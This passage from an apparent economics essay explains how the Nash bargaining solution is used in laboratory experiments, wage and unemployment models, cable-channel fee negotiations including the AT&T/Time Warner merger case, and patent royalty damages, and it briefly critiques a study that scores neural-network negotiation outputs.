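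Another reply is that the theory describes experienced bargainers. Anbarci and Feltovich found the same weak response in early and late rounds, so a little practice does not seem to be enough. But a laboratory session can't reproduce years of professional negotiating, and we need field evidence, such as pay settlements, to test the theory on people with that experience.

An arbitrator can recommend the Nash solution even if untrained people do not choose it, but may have trouble getting both sides to accept it. In the poker-chip experiment, the arbitrator would have recommended 60 cents for one student and 30 for the other, although every pair preferred 40 each. In nearly two thirds of the pairs that failed to agree about the hens, the person with the lower no-deal payoff refused to earn less than their partner, even when the offer would have left them better off than with no deal.

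### Recorded negotiations and AI models

AI researchers have collected many human negotiations to train models. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) uses two of these collections. In CaSiNo, pairs divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other person values them.

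Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on each collection to generate payoffs like those in the recorded deals. The generated payoffs reached 5.6 per cent of the largest possible Nash product for CaSiNo and 67.5 per cent for Deal or No Deal. Steering the networks towards larger Nash products raised these figures to 54.2 and 88.7 per cent.

Scoring a deal as a percentage of the Nash solution's product makes each person's shortfall look larger than it is. If both people get 82 per cent of what the Nash solution would give them, the product is only about 67 per cent of its maximum. The benchmark is also doubtful, because Singh and colleagues did not work out which deals each pair could have reached. They assumed that the efficient edge was always a quarter of a circle, with each person's best outcome worth 1. Under that assumption, two people with identical tastes who share everything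 equally get 0.5 each and score only 50 per cent, although they have reached the Nash solution.

The CaSiNo figure is especially hard to believe as a description of people. Three other types of network trained on the same deals scored less than 0.1 per cent, which would mean that in nearly every deal at least one person gained almost nothing. The networks produce only pairs of payoffs and do not hold conversations, so their scores do not show how well a language model would negotiate. A better test would work out the possible deals from each pair's own values for the items, then compare the actual deal with the Nash solution. Researchers could test language models the same way by giving them the same items and values.

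## Wage bargaining

Predicting pay is one of the main uses of the Nash solution outside the laboratory. In the standard model of unemployment, the wage also determines how many people employers want to hire, so a wrong assumption about bargaining leads to wrong predictions about unemployment.

### Why a filled job creates a surplus

Workers and employers have something to bargain over because it takes time to find an equally good job or an equally good worker. If they could do so immediately, a worker who disliked the pay would leave, and an employer who thought it too high would hire someone else. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides built the standard model around this delay.

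Once a suitable applicant and an employer have met, both lose something if they part. Hall (2005) explains in *Employment Fluctuations with Equilibrium Wage Stickiness* that this creates a gap between the lowest wage the worker would accept and the highest the employer would pay. Hall and Milgrom (2007) estimate the gap for a typical American job in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*. Over its whole life, the job yields 636 days' worth of production. The worker would need wages worth at least 616 days to accept it, so they bargain over the remaining 20.

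In the model, the number of new hires depends on the number of unemployed people and the number of open vacancies. Economists call this relationship the matching function and usually assume that doubling both numbers doubles the hires. Keeping a vacancy open costs money, and employers add vacancies until the expected profit from a hire only just covers that cost. An unfilled vacancy is therefore worth nothing to them, so if wage talks fail, the employer gets zero and the worker gets the value of being unemployed.

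### The wage rule

Let p be the worker's output, w the wage, d the value of unemployment and α the worker's bargaining weight. The surplus is p − d, and the weighted Nash solution gives the worker d plus a fraction α of it, so

w = αp + (1 − α)d.

If output is 100, the value of unemployment is 60 and the bargaining weights are equal, the wage is 80. Raising the value of unemployment by 10 raises the wage by 5. If the worker's weight were 0.1, the wage would be 64, and the same increase would raise it by 9. The pay of workers with little bargaining power should therefore closely follow the value of unemployment.

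The value of unemployment includes the prospect of finding another job, and so depends on what other employers pay. If an unemployed person receives b (including the value of free time) and expects to be unemployed for a fraction τ of the time after leaving this job, then, ignoring interest,

d = τb + (1 − τ)w′,

where w′ is the wage in later jobs. Suppose that b is 40, τ is 0.1 and every job pays the same. With equal weights, the wage is then 94.5 and the value of unemployment is 89.1, far above the 40 that the person receives while out of work.

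### The Hosios condition

A wage that satisfies both parties can still lead employers to open too many vacancies or too few. Suppose that 100 vacancies produce 50 hires a month, and that 1 per cent more vacancies would produce 0.5 per cent more hires. An employer who opens one more vacancy has a 50 per cent chance of filling it that month, but total hires rise by only about 0.25, because the new vacancy attracts some workers whom other employers would have hired.

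If each hire creates a surplus of 20, the extra vacancy adds 5 to the economy as a whole. The employer expects to gain half of its share of that surplus, which equals 5 only if its share is one half. Employers open too many vacancies if their share is larger than that and too few if it is smaller.

*On The Efficiency of Matching and Related Models of Search and Unemployment* (Hosios, 1990) gave general conditions for efficiency in such markets. In the standard model, hiring is efficient when the worker's bargaining weight equals the percentage by which hires rise when unemployment rises by 1 per cent. Most estimates that Hall and Milgrom cite imply an efficient weight of 0.5 to 0.7, but one for the United States implies 0.23.

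Bargaining does not ensure that the actual weight equals the efficient one. The actual weight may reflect the parties' patience or the risk that talks break down, while the efficient weight depends on how easily workers and employers find each other. A worker and an employer bargain after they have met, so neither has a reason to consider how their wage affects other people's searches.

The condition also changes if extra vacancies affect the quality of matches as well as their number. For example, workers might find jobs that suit them better when they have more to choose from. *Efficiency in Search and Matching Models*, by Mangin and Julien, shows that employers' share should then also reflect the effect of their vacancies on the average surplus.

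### Shimer's puzzle

The wage rule also makes it hard for the model to produce realistic recessions. In *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies*, Shimer (2005) found that the standard deviation of the American ratio of vacancies to unemployment is almost 20 times that of average labor productivity. The model predicts that the two should be nearly equal. In the 1951 to 2001 data covered by an earlier version, Shimer (2003), the ratio twice rose to double its trend and five times fell to half its trend or less, while productivity moved more than 5 per cent from its trend only once.

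When productivity rises in the model, employers want to hire more people. Unemployed workers then find jobs faster, which makes unemployment less of a threat and pushes up wages. The higher wages absorb most of the extra output, so employers have little reason to open more vacancies. Shimer showed that the ratio of vacancies to unemployment is nearly proportional to p − b. If b is 40 and output rises from 100 to 101, this difference rises 1.7 per cent, from 60 to 61.

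If b were 95, the same increase in output would raise the difference by 20 per cent, from 5 to 6. Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii proposed a solution of this kind, in which people are almost as well off unemployed as employed. Hall and Milgrom object that such people would respond to temporary changes in pay far more than real workers do. They estimate that b, which includes benefits and the value of free time, is 71 per cent of output.

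Mortensen and Nagypál (2006), in *More on Unemployment and Vacancy Fluctuations*, argue that Shimer and others exaggerate the need for rigid wages. The puzzle is smaller than it first appears partly because unemployment also changes for reasons unrelated to productivity. Hall and Milgrom therefore try to explain only the variation in unemployment that they can attribute to productivity. This part has a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points, compared with 1.50 for unemployment as a whole, and the standard model produces only 0.17.

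### Delay as the fallback

Hall and Milgrom keep the rest of the model but change what happens during a disagreement. They argue that a worker and an employer who have found each other would both lose by parting, so neither can credibly threaten to leave. By the outside-option principle, the value of unemployment should then have little effect on the wage. Each side can instead threaten to delay agreement. Hall and Milgrom compare this to talks in which General Motors and its union prepare for a strike by building up stocks of cars and strike funds but never seriously consider parting for good.

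In a one-period version of their model, the worker gets 71 during a day's delay and the employer loses 23. The Nash product is

(w − 71)(100 − w + 23),

which is largest at a wage of 97. If output rises to 101, the wage rises by only 0.5, so the employer's profit rises from 3 to 3.5, or by 17 per cent. With unemployment as the fallback and the same value of 71, profit would rise by about 3 per cent.

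The full model includes a small daily chance that the job disappears during the talks and the worker has to search again. This gives unemployment some influence on the wage. The table shows Hall and Milgrom's comparison of three versions of the model.

| Version | Value of not working, as a share of output | Rise in wage per extra dollar of output | Standard deviation of unemployment, percentage points |
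|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment as fallback | 0.71 | $0.93 | 0.17 |
| Unemployment as fallback, high value of not working | 0.93 | $0.71 | 0.68 |
| Delay as fallback | 0.71 | $0.69 | 0.68 |

The match in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hall and Milgrom set the probability that the job disappears so that the model would produce it. They also set the employer's cost of delay, about $37 a day for a worker who produces $160 a day, to match average unemployment. That cost is hard to check, because in the model the parties agree at once and never pay it. The results are also sensitive to recruiting costs. If these were twice as high, a 1 per cent rise in productivity would reduce the unemployment rate by 11.5 per cent of its level instead of 20 per cent.

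Another reply to Shimer keeps unemployment as the fallback but makes wages slow to change. In *Unemployment Fluctuations with Staggered Nash Wage Bargaining* (Gertler and Trigari, 2009), firms and workers bargain only at intervals, and new hires receive the existing wage. When productivity rises between negotiations, employers keep more of the gain and hire more people. The size of this effect depends heavily on the average time between wage changes, which economists can compare with data.

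### The Austrian benefit reforms

If unemployment is the fallback, higher unemployment benefits should raise the pay of people who have jobs. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) tested this with four Austrian reforms (1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001), each of which raised benefits for workers in some earnings brackets but not in others. Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth in the two groups, using records of about 1.75 million workers. Austria suits the test because people who quit can claim benefits after only four weeks, so any worker can use them as a fallback.

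To calculate what the Nash rule predicts, they needed the worker's bargaining weight. Earlier studies found that pay rises by about 10 cents when a firm's output per worker rises by a dollar, which suggests a weight of 0.1. They also estimated that workers who leave a job spend about 10 per cent of the following years on benefits. An extra dollar of benefits therefore raises the wage by about 9 cents directly. It also raises the wages that workers can expect in later jobs, which improves their fallback further. The total effect is

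(1 − α)τ / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − τ)],

or about 48 cents. Allowing for time spent with neither a job nor benefits reduces this to 24 cents.

The measured effect was close to zero. In the preferred estimates, an extra dollar of benefits changed wages by −0.7 cents after one year and −1.4 cents after two, and Jäger and colleagues ruled out increases of more than about 3 cents. Assuming a higher bargaining weight for workers lowers the predicted increase, but it is still 9 cents with equal weights, and only a weight close to 1 would fit the results. The response was also near zero among workers likely to spend a long time on benefits, for whom the predicted increase exceeded 60 cents.

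Defenders of the Nash rule have several possible answers. Wages may adjust slowly, but two years should be enough for many of them to change. Workers may not know what benefits they would get, but Austrians in a survey expected an average of 64 per cent of their pay, and actual recipients got 65 per cent. Individuals may have little to negotiate because collective agreements cover about 95 per cent of Austrian workers, but these agreements set minimum pay, and average pay in manufacturing was more than 20 per cent above the minimum. When Jäger and colleagues compared firms instead of individual workers, they found increases of 4 to 7 cents and could rule out increases above 16 cents.

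A better explanation is that unemployment is the wrong fallback for most people with jobs. A worker may use another employer's offer as a fallback, or both sides may expect to keep negotiating until they agree. Either possibility would explain the results for workers who stayed in their jobs, who made up most of the sample, and the Nash solution could still describe how the two sides divide the surplus.

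People hired out of unemployment provide a sharper test because they usually have no other job to return to, and if they draw benefits while they negotiate, higher benefits make delay easier to bear. In the one-period version of Hall and Milgrom's model, an extra dollar of benefits would raise their pay by 50 cents. The Austrian estimates for these workers after two years are near zero, but the margin of error is 30 to 40 cents either way, so the lower predictions remain possible.

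### Is pay bargained at all?

Employers may also post a wage that applicants can only accept or refuse. In *Wage Setting Protocols and Labor Market Conditions*, Rabinovich, Samaniego de la Parra and Wolthoff (2024) describe how posting a wage lets a firm commit to paying less than it would have to pay after negotiating, but prevents it from responding if the applicant gets a better offer.

Hall and Krueger's *Evidence on the Determinants of the Choice Between Wage Posting and Wage Bargaining* reports an American survey in which a third of workers said they had bargained over pay before accepting their job. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and found that most are willing to negotiate pay individually. The gap between men's and women's pay is 3 percentage points larger in firms that set pay this way.

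Holzheu and Robin (2026), in *Wage Bargaining and Wage Posting Firms*, find a much lower share of bargaining firms, about 24 per cent in Germany and 23 per cent in Austria. Definitions explain at least part of the difference. Caldwell and colleagues count firms that are willing to bargain and define bargaining more broadly than an exchange of offers, while Holzheu and Robin's bargaining firms raise pay to match outside offers. Such firms should have more unequal pay, and workers who join them from wage-posting firms should at first accept a pay cut because they expect raises later.

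Posted wages could explain part of the Austrian result, but probably not all of it. If 23 per cent of workers bargained as the Nash rule predicts and posted wages did not respond, an extra dollar of benefits would still raise average pay by 6 to 11 cents. Posted wages may well respond too, since higher benefits raise the lowest wage an unemployed person will accept.

Bargaining seems to be most common among well-paid workers, so the Nash wage rule is most plausible for them. Their fallback is often another job. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2021) studied people in Washington State who held two jobs. When the second job began to pay more, people in the lower parts of the wage distribution became more likely to leave their main job, but their pay there did not rise, as one would expect if the employer had posted a wage. The results pointed to bargaining only in the top quarter of the distribution.

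## Supplier contracts and mergers

The wage models above treat each worker and employer as a separate pair. A firm that buys from several suppliers can't bargain with each one in isolation, because the value of one supplier depends on which others the firm has. A cable company with three news channels gains little from a fourth, and an insurer can manage without one hospital if its customers can use another nearby.

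Economists usually model these linked negotiations with Nash-in-Nash, which *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2019) calls a workhorse of applied research. Each pair of firms divides its own surplus by the Nash solution, taking all other contracts as given. The contracts must also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no pair would change its contract while the others stayed the same.

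Suppose a cable distributor earns 15 if it carries two similar channels, 10 if it carries only one, and nothing if it carries neither. The channels have no costs and no other income. Given a contract with one channel, the other adds 5 to the distributor's profit. With equal bargaining weights, each channel therefore gets a fee of 2.5, and the distributor keeps 10. More generally, if an agreement adds D to the distributor's profit and C to the channel's before any fee, and the channel's bargaining weight is β, the fee is

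βD − (1 − β)C.

Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky introduced this approach in 1988 to study when firms gain by merging. If the two channels merge and negotiate as one, the distributor loses both if talks break down. Together the channels get half of 15, or 7.5, instead of 5. Collard-Wexler and colleagues note that hospital mergers can raise prices in the same way, because losing several hospitals may hurt an insurer more than the separate losses added together. American private insurers paid hospitals $403 billion in 2015, mostly at negotiated prices. Similar models have been used in hospital merger cases.

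### Why the other contracts stay fixed

For a long time, the main justification for Nash-in-Nash assumed that each firm sends a separate representative to every negotiation, and that these representatives can't talk to each other until they have finished. This is unrealistic, because a distributor's negotiator whose talks with one channel were going badly would surely tell the colleague negotiating with the other.

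Collard-Wexler and colleagues replaced this story with a version of Rubinstein's alternating offers. In odd-numbered rounds, every distributor makes private offers to all the channels it has not yet signed, and in even-numbered rounds the channels make the offers. A signed contract is final, and after each round everyone learns who has signed what. Under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which all the firms sign at once, and their fees approach the Nash-in-Nash fees as the rounds get shorter.

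In this equilibrium, a channel that refuses an offer expects all the other contracts to go ahead and its own to follow one round later. The two parties to the refused contract lose only what it would have added in the meantime, given all the others, and this is the surplus that Nash-in-Nash divides.

One set of conditions requires that losing several partners at once cost a firm at least as much as the separate losses added together. Similar channels meet this requirement, since losing both costs the distributor 15 and losing either one costs it 5. A car maker fails it if it needs parts from three suppliers and earns 1 with all three but nothing otherwise, because losing all three costs it 1, the same as losing any one. Each supplier adds 1, so each would get 0.5, and the car maker would pay 1.5 to earn 1 when it would do better to sign nothing. If it has to pay only when all three suppliers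 sign, the fees fall to 0.25 each and the car maker keeps 0.25.

The theorem also assumes that firms pay each other lump sums. Cable distributors usually pay per subscriber, which affects the prices they charge viewers and how they compete. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover cable television, although economists often apply Nash-in-Nash to it.

### Renegotiation after a breakdown

Under Nash-in-Nash, a distributor that lost one of the two channels would keep paying the other 2.5. But the remaining channel would then add 10 to the distributor's profit instead of 5, so it would have good reason to demand a fee of 5. If everyone expects this, the distributor has more to lose from a breakdown. It would keep 15 minus two fees if it signs both channels but only 5 if it loses one, so the Nash solution gives each channel a fee of 3.33.

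The choice between these assumptions matters for merger policy. Under Nash-in-Nash, a merger of the two channels raises their total fees by half, from 5 to 7.5. With renegotiation, it raises them by only an eighth, from 6.67 to 7.5. Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019), in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, compare Nash-in-Nash with an alternative they call Nash-in-Shapley. They also find that Nash-in-Nash makes a market look more competitive before a merger, and so makes the merger look more harmful.

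Froeb and colleagues also object that Nash-in-Nash fees depend on who collects the profit. Suppose that viewers pay the channels instead of the distributor, and nothing else about the market changes. Each channel earns 7.5 when the distributor carries both, so the total is still 15. Each channel gives the distributor half of its 7.5, so the distributor ends up with 7.5 instead of 10.

Nash-in-Nash can also leave out threats involving firms that end up without a contract. If the distributor has room for only one of two identical channels, the model takes the choice of channel as given and sets the fee at 5. But the distributor could threaten to switch to the excluded channel, which would accept a fee near zero. Collard-Wexler and colleagues cite several studies of American health care in which insurers can threaten to switch to excluded hospitals.

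### Estimating bargaining weights in cable television

American television distributors sold channels in large bundles, and many people wanted a law that would let viewers buy channels one at a time. Crawford and Yurukoglu (2012) used the model to study this proposal in *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets*. The law's effect on viewers would depend on the new fees that distributors negotiated for each channel.

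Crawford and Yurukoglu first estimated how much households would pay for about fifty channels, using data on what people watched and which bundles they bought. They assumed that people value a channel more if they watch it more. They then estimated what each distributor paid for each channel, using industry averages and the prices and bundles that distributors chose. Finally, they looked for the bargaining weights that would make Nash-in-Nash produce those fees. This last step is possible because supplying an existing channel to one more distributor costs almost nothing. Otherwise, a high fee could reflect either a high cost or a strong bargaining position.

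Most of the distributors' weights were between 0.25 and 0.75. This counts against models in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the weights would then be 0 or 1. Distributors usually had more weight than small channel owners and less than large ones such as Disney or Viacom.

The next table shows the predicted effects of selling channels separately, first with the old fees and then with fees renegotiated under the same bargaining weights.

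| | Old fees | Renegotiated fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid by distributors | no change | +103.0% |
| Consumers' gain from television | +19.2% | +0.2% |
| Industry profits | −12.7% | +4.8% |
| Total benefit | +4.1% | +2.4% |

Fees roughly double because a channel sold separately can charge a high price to its keenest viewers. In a bundle, the same fee would raise the price for everyone, including people who never watch the channel. Under other assumptions about demand and prices, the effect on consumers ranged from a 5.4 per cent loss to the 0.2 per cent gain shown in the table.

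Whether the regulation appears to help viewers therefore depends on the bargaining model. If fees rose half as much as predicted, consumers would gain 18.5 per cent, and if they rose twice as much, consumers would lose 27.6 per cent. The model is also the hardest part of the study to check. Crawford and Yurukoglu inferred the weights from the fees, so any mistake about what happens after a breakdown would distort the weights, which might then change under a new law. In earlier versions, they let all the other firms renegotiate after a breakdown. This changed the weights but not the main conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring.

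### When a channel's owner buys a distributor

A vertical merger, between a supplier and one of its customers, can change fees even though it removes no competitor. Suppose a channel is worth 10 to a distributor and brings its owner 2 in advertising if the distributor carries it. At a fee of p, the distributor gains 10 − p and the owner gains p + 2. The two gains are equal at a fee of 4.

Now suppose the channel's owner buys a rival distributor. If the talks fail and the first distributor loses the channel, some of its subscribers will switch to the rival, which will gain 1. The owner now gives up that gain by signing a contract, so its gain from an agreement falls to p + 1 and the fee rises to 4.5. The first distributor pays more even though no blackout (the industry's term for such a withdrawal) takes place.

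If the bargaining weights are unequal, the merger raises the fee by the distributor's weight times the gain from a blackout. With a weight of 0.75, the distributor would pay 1 before the merger and 1.75 after it. With a weight of zero, it would already pay 10 before the merger, and the merger could not raise the fee.

The merger can also lower prices. Before it, the channel's owner adds a margin to the fee it charges the distributor, and the distributor adds another to the price viewers pay. After they merge, the fee is no longer a real cost to the combined company, so it has a reason to charge its own subscribers less. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalization. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, by Crawford, Lee and colleagues, estimates a model with both effects, using data on regional sports channels from 2000 to 2010.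 Whether viewers gain or lose from a particular merger depends on which effect is larger.

### The AT&T and Time Warner case

In October 2016 AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner in a deal worth $108 billion. AT&T was the largest pay-television distributor in the United States, mainly through its satellite service, DirecTV. Time Warner owned HBO, the Warner Bros. studio and Turner Broadcasting, whose channels included CNN, TNT and TBS. The Department of Justice sued to stop the merger in November 2017. It lost at trial in June 2018 and on appeal in 2019 (*United States of America v. AT&T, Inc*, D.C. Circuit).

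The government argued that the merger would raise fees as in the example. If Turner's talks with a rival distributor failed, some of the rival's subscribers would move to AT&T. A blackout would therefore cost the merged company less than it had cost Time Warner alone, so Turner could hold out for higher fees.

The economist Carl Shapiro, the government's expert witness, estimated the size of this effect. The calculation depends mainly on the share of subscribers a rival would lose in a blackout, the share of those who would choose AT&T, and AT&T's profit on each. Suppose 10 per cent would leave, 30 per cent of them would choose AT&T, and AT&T would make a profit of $40 a month on each. A blackout would then be worth $1.20 a month to AT&T for every subscriber the rival started with. With equal bargaining weights, the rival's fee would rise by 60 cents. If only 5 per cent would leave, the fee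 would rise by 30 cents.

With his own inputs, Shapiro predicted that rival distributors would pay $587 million a year more for Turner's channels, and that AT&T would save $352 million a year by eliminating double margins. He separately estimated how much of these changes each company would pass on to its customers. He arrived at a net cost to consumers of $286 million in 2016, and more in later years.

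AT&T's main economic witness, Dennis Carlton, studied what happened to fees when other channel owners and distributors merged or separated: Comcast's merger with NBC Universal in 2011, News Corp.'s separation from DirecTV in 2008, and Time Warner's separation from Time Warner Cable in 2009. He found no statistically significant effect on fees, and many of his estimates showed a decrease. Executives from NBC Universal and Turner also testified that having a distributor in the same company had never affected their negotiations.

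Shapiro replied that these mergers were of different types. The Comcast merger is a particularly awkward comparison because the government allowed it only on conditions. If a distributor and NBC Universal could not agree, the distributor could ask for arbitration and keep the channels in the meantime. Stable fees after that merger could mean the theory was wrong or the conditions worked.

Turner made a similar offer a week after the government sued. It promised about 1,000 distributors that for the next seven years they could take a dispute to an arbitrator, who would have to choose one side's final offer. Turner's channels would stay on air until the arbitrator decided. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final, Corrected Brief of Appellant United States of America* (2018), only 20 distributors had accepted by the time of the trial. But the offer was irrevocable, so the others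 may have seen no need to hurry.

Arbitration changes the disagreement point. If the distributor in the example can keep the channel and expects an arbitrator to set a fee of 4, it has no reason to pay 4.5 to avoid a blackout. Shapiro's model left out the arbitration offers, and he acknowledged that including them would require "a completely different model".

### Why the courts rejected the prediction

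Richard Leon, the trial judge, accepted that Nash's theory could apply to negotiations over television fees, but found that the government had not shown that this merger would increase Turner's leverage enough to raise them. He gave more weight to Carlton's data and the executives' testimony than to Shapiro's prediction, and he doubted some of Shapiro's inputs. For example, the estimate of how many subscribers would leave came from a consultant's report for the distributor Charter, and Shapiro had not known that someone changed the figure after the consultants presented the report. The model also left out existing long-term contracts, which would limit Turner's ability to raise fees until about 2021.

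The appeal court could overturn these findings only if they were clearly wrong. It acknowledged that Leon had made "some problematic statements" about bargaining, but it decided that the evidence as a whole supported his conclusion. It also thought the arbitration offers made most of the dispute over economic theory irrelevant for seven years. The judges did not set a general legal standard for vertical mergers, and they said the government does not always have to predict a price increase to win such a case.

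The ruling therefore allows the same theory to be used in later cases. The Federal Communications Commission had already used the theory in 2011, when it relied on DirecTV's analysis to set conditions for the Comcast merger. DirecTV, which AT&T did not yet own, had argued that the merger would significantly increase the fees other distributors paid. Leon gave these statements little weight, partly because DirecTV had made them as a competitor of Comcast.

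### Economists' criticism of the ruling

Salop (2018), in *The AT&T/Time Warner Merger*, argues that Leon misunderstood the role of threats when he concluded that Turner could not credibly threaten a long blackout because it would cost Turner too much. Bargaining theory does not require anyone to carry out a threat, and in the example the fee rises even though both sides would still lose from a blackout. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final, Corrected Reply Brief of Appellant United States of America* (2018) added that Leon had accepted that Turner had bargaining leverage before the merger. That leverage came mainly from the threat of a blackout, and the merger could only make a blackout less costly to Turner's owner.

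Time Warner's chief executive, Jeff Bewkes, had compared the change to having a 950-pound weight fall on the company instead of a 1,000-pound one. This is a poor argument against the Nash solution, because with equal bargaining weights and transferable money, reducing one side's loss by 50 moves the price by 25, however large the remaining loss is. Bewkes may still have been right about how negotiators behave, since subjects in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment responded to such changes only about half as much as the theory predicts.

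A better version of Leon's doubt is that, if neither side would ever accept a permanent blackout, the real threat may be to delay an agreement, as in a strike. Salop considers such threats credible, and Turner had withdrawn its channels four times since 2006. But fewer subscribers would probably switch providers during a short blackout, so a model based on delay might predict a smaller rise in fees than Shapiro's did.

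Salop also objects to the idea that Turner's negotiators would ignore AT&T's interests. A company normally tries to maximize its total profit. If courts assumed otherwise, Coca-Cola and Pepsi could defend a merger by promising that each division would pursue only its own profit. Leon accepted that the merger would eliminate double margins, which happens only if the divisions act in their common interest. The appeal court replied that a merged company may be able to cut its own costs without being able to charge other companies more. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why Turner would consider AT&T's profits when supplying AT&T and ignore them when supplying a rival.

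Salop credits the economist William Rogerson with noticing another inconsistency. Leon accepted that falling advertising revenue had pushed up channels' fees. In the example, a fall in advertising revenue from 2 to 1 raises the fee from 4 to 4.5, as the merger does, because either change makes an agreement worth 1 less to the channel's owner.

Salop, who had advised a company worried about the merger, also criticizes the government for accepting the full $352 million in savings without asking whether AT&T and Time Warner could have achieved them by contract. They might, for instance, have replaced the per-subscriber fee with a fixed payment, so that AT&T paid nothing more for an extra subscriber.

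Carlton, Israel and Shampine (2019), in *Lessons from AT&T/Time Warner*, defend the ruling. All three worked for the merging companies. Their strongest point is that Shapiro used the wrong disagreement point, because failed talks would not have led to a permanent blackout. They also report that more recent data on inputs such as profit margins turned the predicted harm to consumers into a benefit. The net effect was the difference between two larger effects, so a modest error in either could change its sign. They add that many television contracts entitle a distributor to terms as good as those its competitors get. A concession to one distributor can then affect what the channel earns from others, whereas Nash-in-Nash treats each negotiation as separate.

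Carlton and colleagues recommend testing such models on past mergers before using them to predict new ones. The AT&T merger offers only a limited test, because the arbitration offers were still in force when AT&T gave up Time Warner in 2022. The fees Turner charged under AT&T could show whether arbitration restrained it, but not what it would have charged if a blackout had remained the alternative to a deal.

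## Patent royalties

In the AT&T case, the judges accepted that Nash's theory could apply but doubted one prediction made with it. In patent cases, American judges have gone further and stopped experts from using the theory in front of juries.

A company that infringes an American patent must pay the owner at least a reasonable royalty. If many companies have already paid the same royalty for the patent, courts normally use that figure. Otherwise, they imagine a negotiation between the owner and the user just before the infringement began. Both sides want a deal and assume that the patent is valid and covers what the user plans to do. Courts base damages on the royalty they would have agreed on.

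Courts find that royalty using fifteen factors from a 1970 case, *Georgia-Pacific v. U.S. Plywood*. These include the royalties paid for similar patents, the invention's advantages over older methods, and whether the two companies compete. The list includes no method for weighing the factors against each other. Sidak (2015) writes in *Bargaining Power and Patent Damages* that opposing experts often apply the factors to the same facts and produce estimates that differ at least tenfold. Nash's rule appealed to experts because it turns a few profit estimates into a single figure.

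### Calculating the royalty

In Sidak's example, a licence would add 100 to a company's profit, while designing a workaround that avoids the patent would add 40. The patent owner gets nothing without a deal. The licence therefore creates a surplus of 60, and an equal split gives a royalty of 30. Sidak warns against splitting the whole 100 and charging 50, because that ignores the workaround.

The royalty depends on both sides' fallbacks, so both need to be measured carefully. The workaround may require a licence for somebody else's patent. If that licence costs 10, the workaround adds only 30, the surplus rises to 70 and the royalty is 35. If there is no such licence fee, but the user is a competitor who would take sales worth 20 from the owner, the surplus falls from 60 to 40. The owner then needs 20 to break even plus half of the surplus, so the royalty is 40.

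If the owner would lose 80, no royalty is acceptable to both sides, because the user would pay at most 60. The law still requires an award, even though the hypothetical negotiation would have failed. Sidak would make the user pay at least 80, arguing that damages must compensate the owner.

### Hold-up

Now suppose the user builds its product before the owner asks for a royalty. Switching to the workaround would then mean redesigning the product and scrapping stock, which would leave the user with only 10. The surplus is now 90, and the same rule gives a royalty of 45. In this situation, which economists call hold-up, the owner can charge more for the same invention because the user has lost its chance to avoid it cheaply.

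Courts try to exclude hold-up by placing the imaginary negotiation before the infringement, when the user is about to start but can still pause and look for alternatives. The trial judge William Alsup (2011) explained in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* that the owner must not have the user "over the barrel" because of later infringement. Oracle's expert had set the negotiation just before the first Android phone shipped in October 2008. Alsup objected that companies developing and testing a product in the United States usually start infringing well before they sell anything. In the example, moving the date from the launch back to the design stage would reduce the royalty from 45 to 30.

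Companies that settle out of court have no such protection, and the patent owner may be able to threaten an injunction, a court order to stop selling the product. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro analyzed this threat in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007). An injunction stops sales of the whole product, even if the patent covers only a small part of it. Suppose the product's other features earn 500, and an injunction would keep it off the market for a fifth of its life during the redesign. Without a licence, the user would lose another 100 in sales. The surplus would be 190 and the royalty 95, which is more than the 60 that the invention adds over the workaround. Lemley and Shapiro favored delaying the injunction until the redesign was ready, which would return the royalty to 45.

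They also worried about products that use many patents, because the combined royalties can make such products unprofitable. Suppose a phone would earn 100 before royalties, and each of nine patent owners can block it. If each owner and the phone's maker split equally what remains after the other eight royalties are paid, each owner gets 10 and the maker keeps 10. With a single owner, the maker would keep 50. A maker that had to spend 20 on development would therefore build the phone if it faced one owner, but not if it faced nine.

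Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, replied in 2008 that Lemley and Shapiro had compared these royalties with too low a benchmark. If inventors should receive most of what their inventions add, a royalty of 45 on an improvement worth 60 is hardly excessive. A bargaining model can't settle how much inventors should receive, but Elhauge's argument doesn't justify the 95 either. In another reply, in 2015, Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine found that quality-adjusted prices fell unusually fast in industries that depend on patents for technical standards, where hold-up should be worst. That is evidence against the most severe predictions, but prices might have fallen even faster without hold-up.

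Standards make hold-up easier because phones and networks from different companies must work together. Engineers can often choose among several technologies before they agree on a standard, but afterwards manufacturers have to use the one they chose. Standards bodies therefore usually ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. One interpretation is that the owner may charge only what it could have got before the standard was fixed, which is 30 in the example. The Federal Circuit, the appeal court for American patent cases, took a similar view in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), holding that the royalty must reflect the value of the invention and exclude any value that comes from the standard's adoption. The promise limits what the parties can divide without determining how they should divide it.

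### The 25 per cent rule

For years, many experts answered that question by assuming that the user would pay a quarter of its expected profit on the product. *The "25% Rule" for Patent Infringement Damages After Uniloc* (Epstein, 2012) traces the rule to a licence that the consultant Robert Goldscheider negotiated in the 1950s for Philco, a maker of televisions. The royalty was 5 per cent of sales, and Philco's licensees made profits of about 20 per cent. But the licence also covered trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights, so it revealed little about the value of any single patent.

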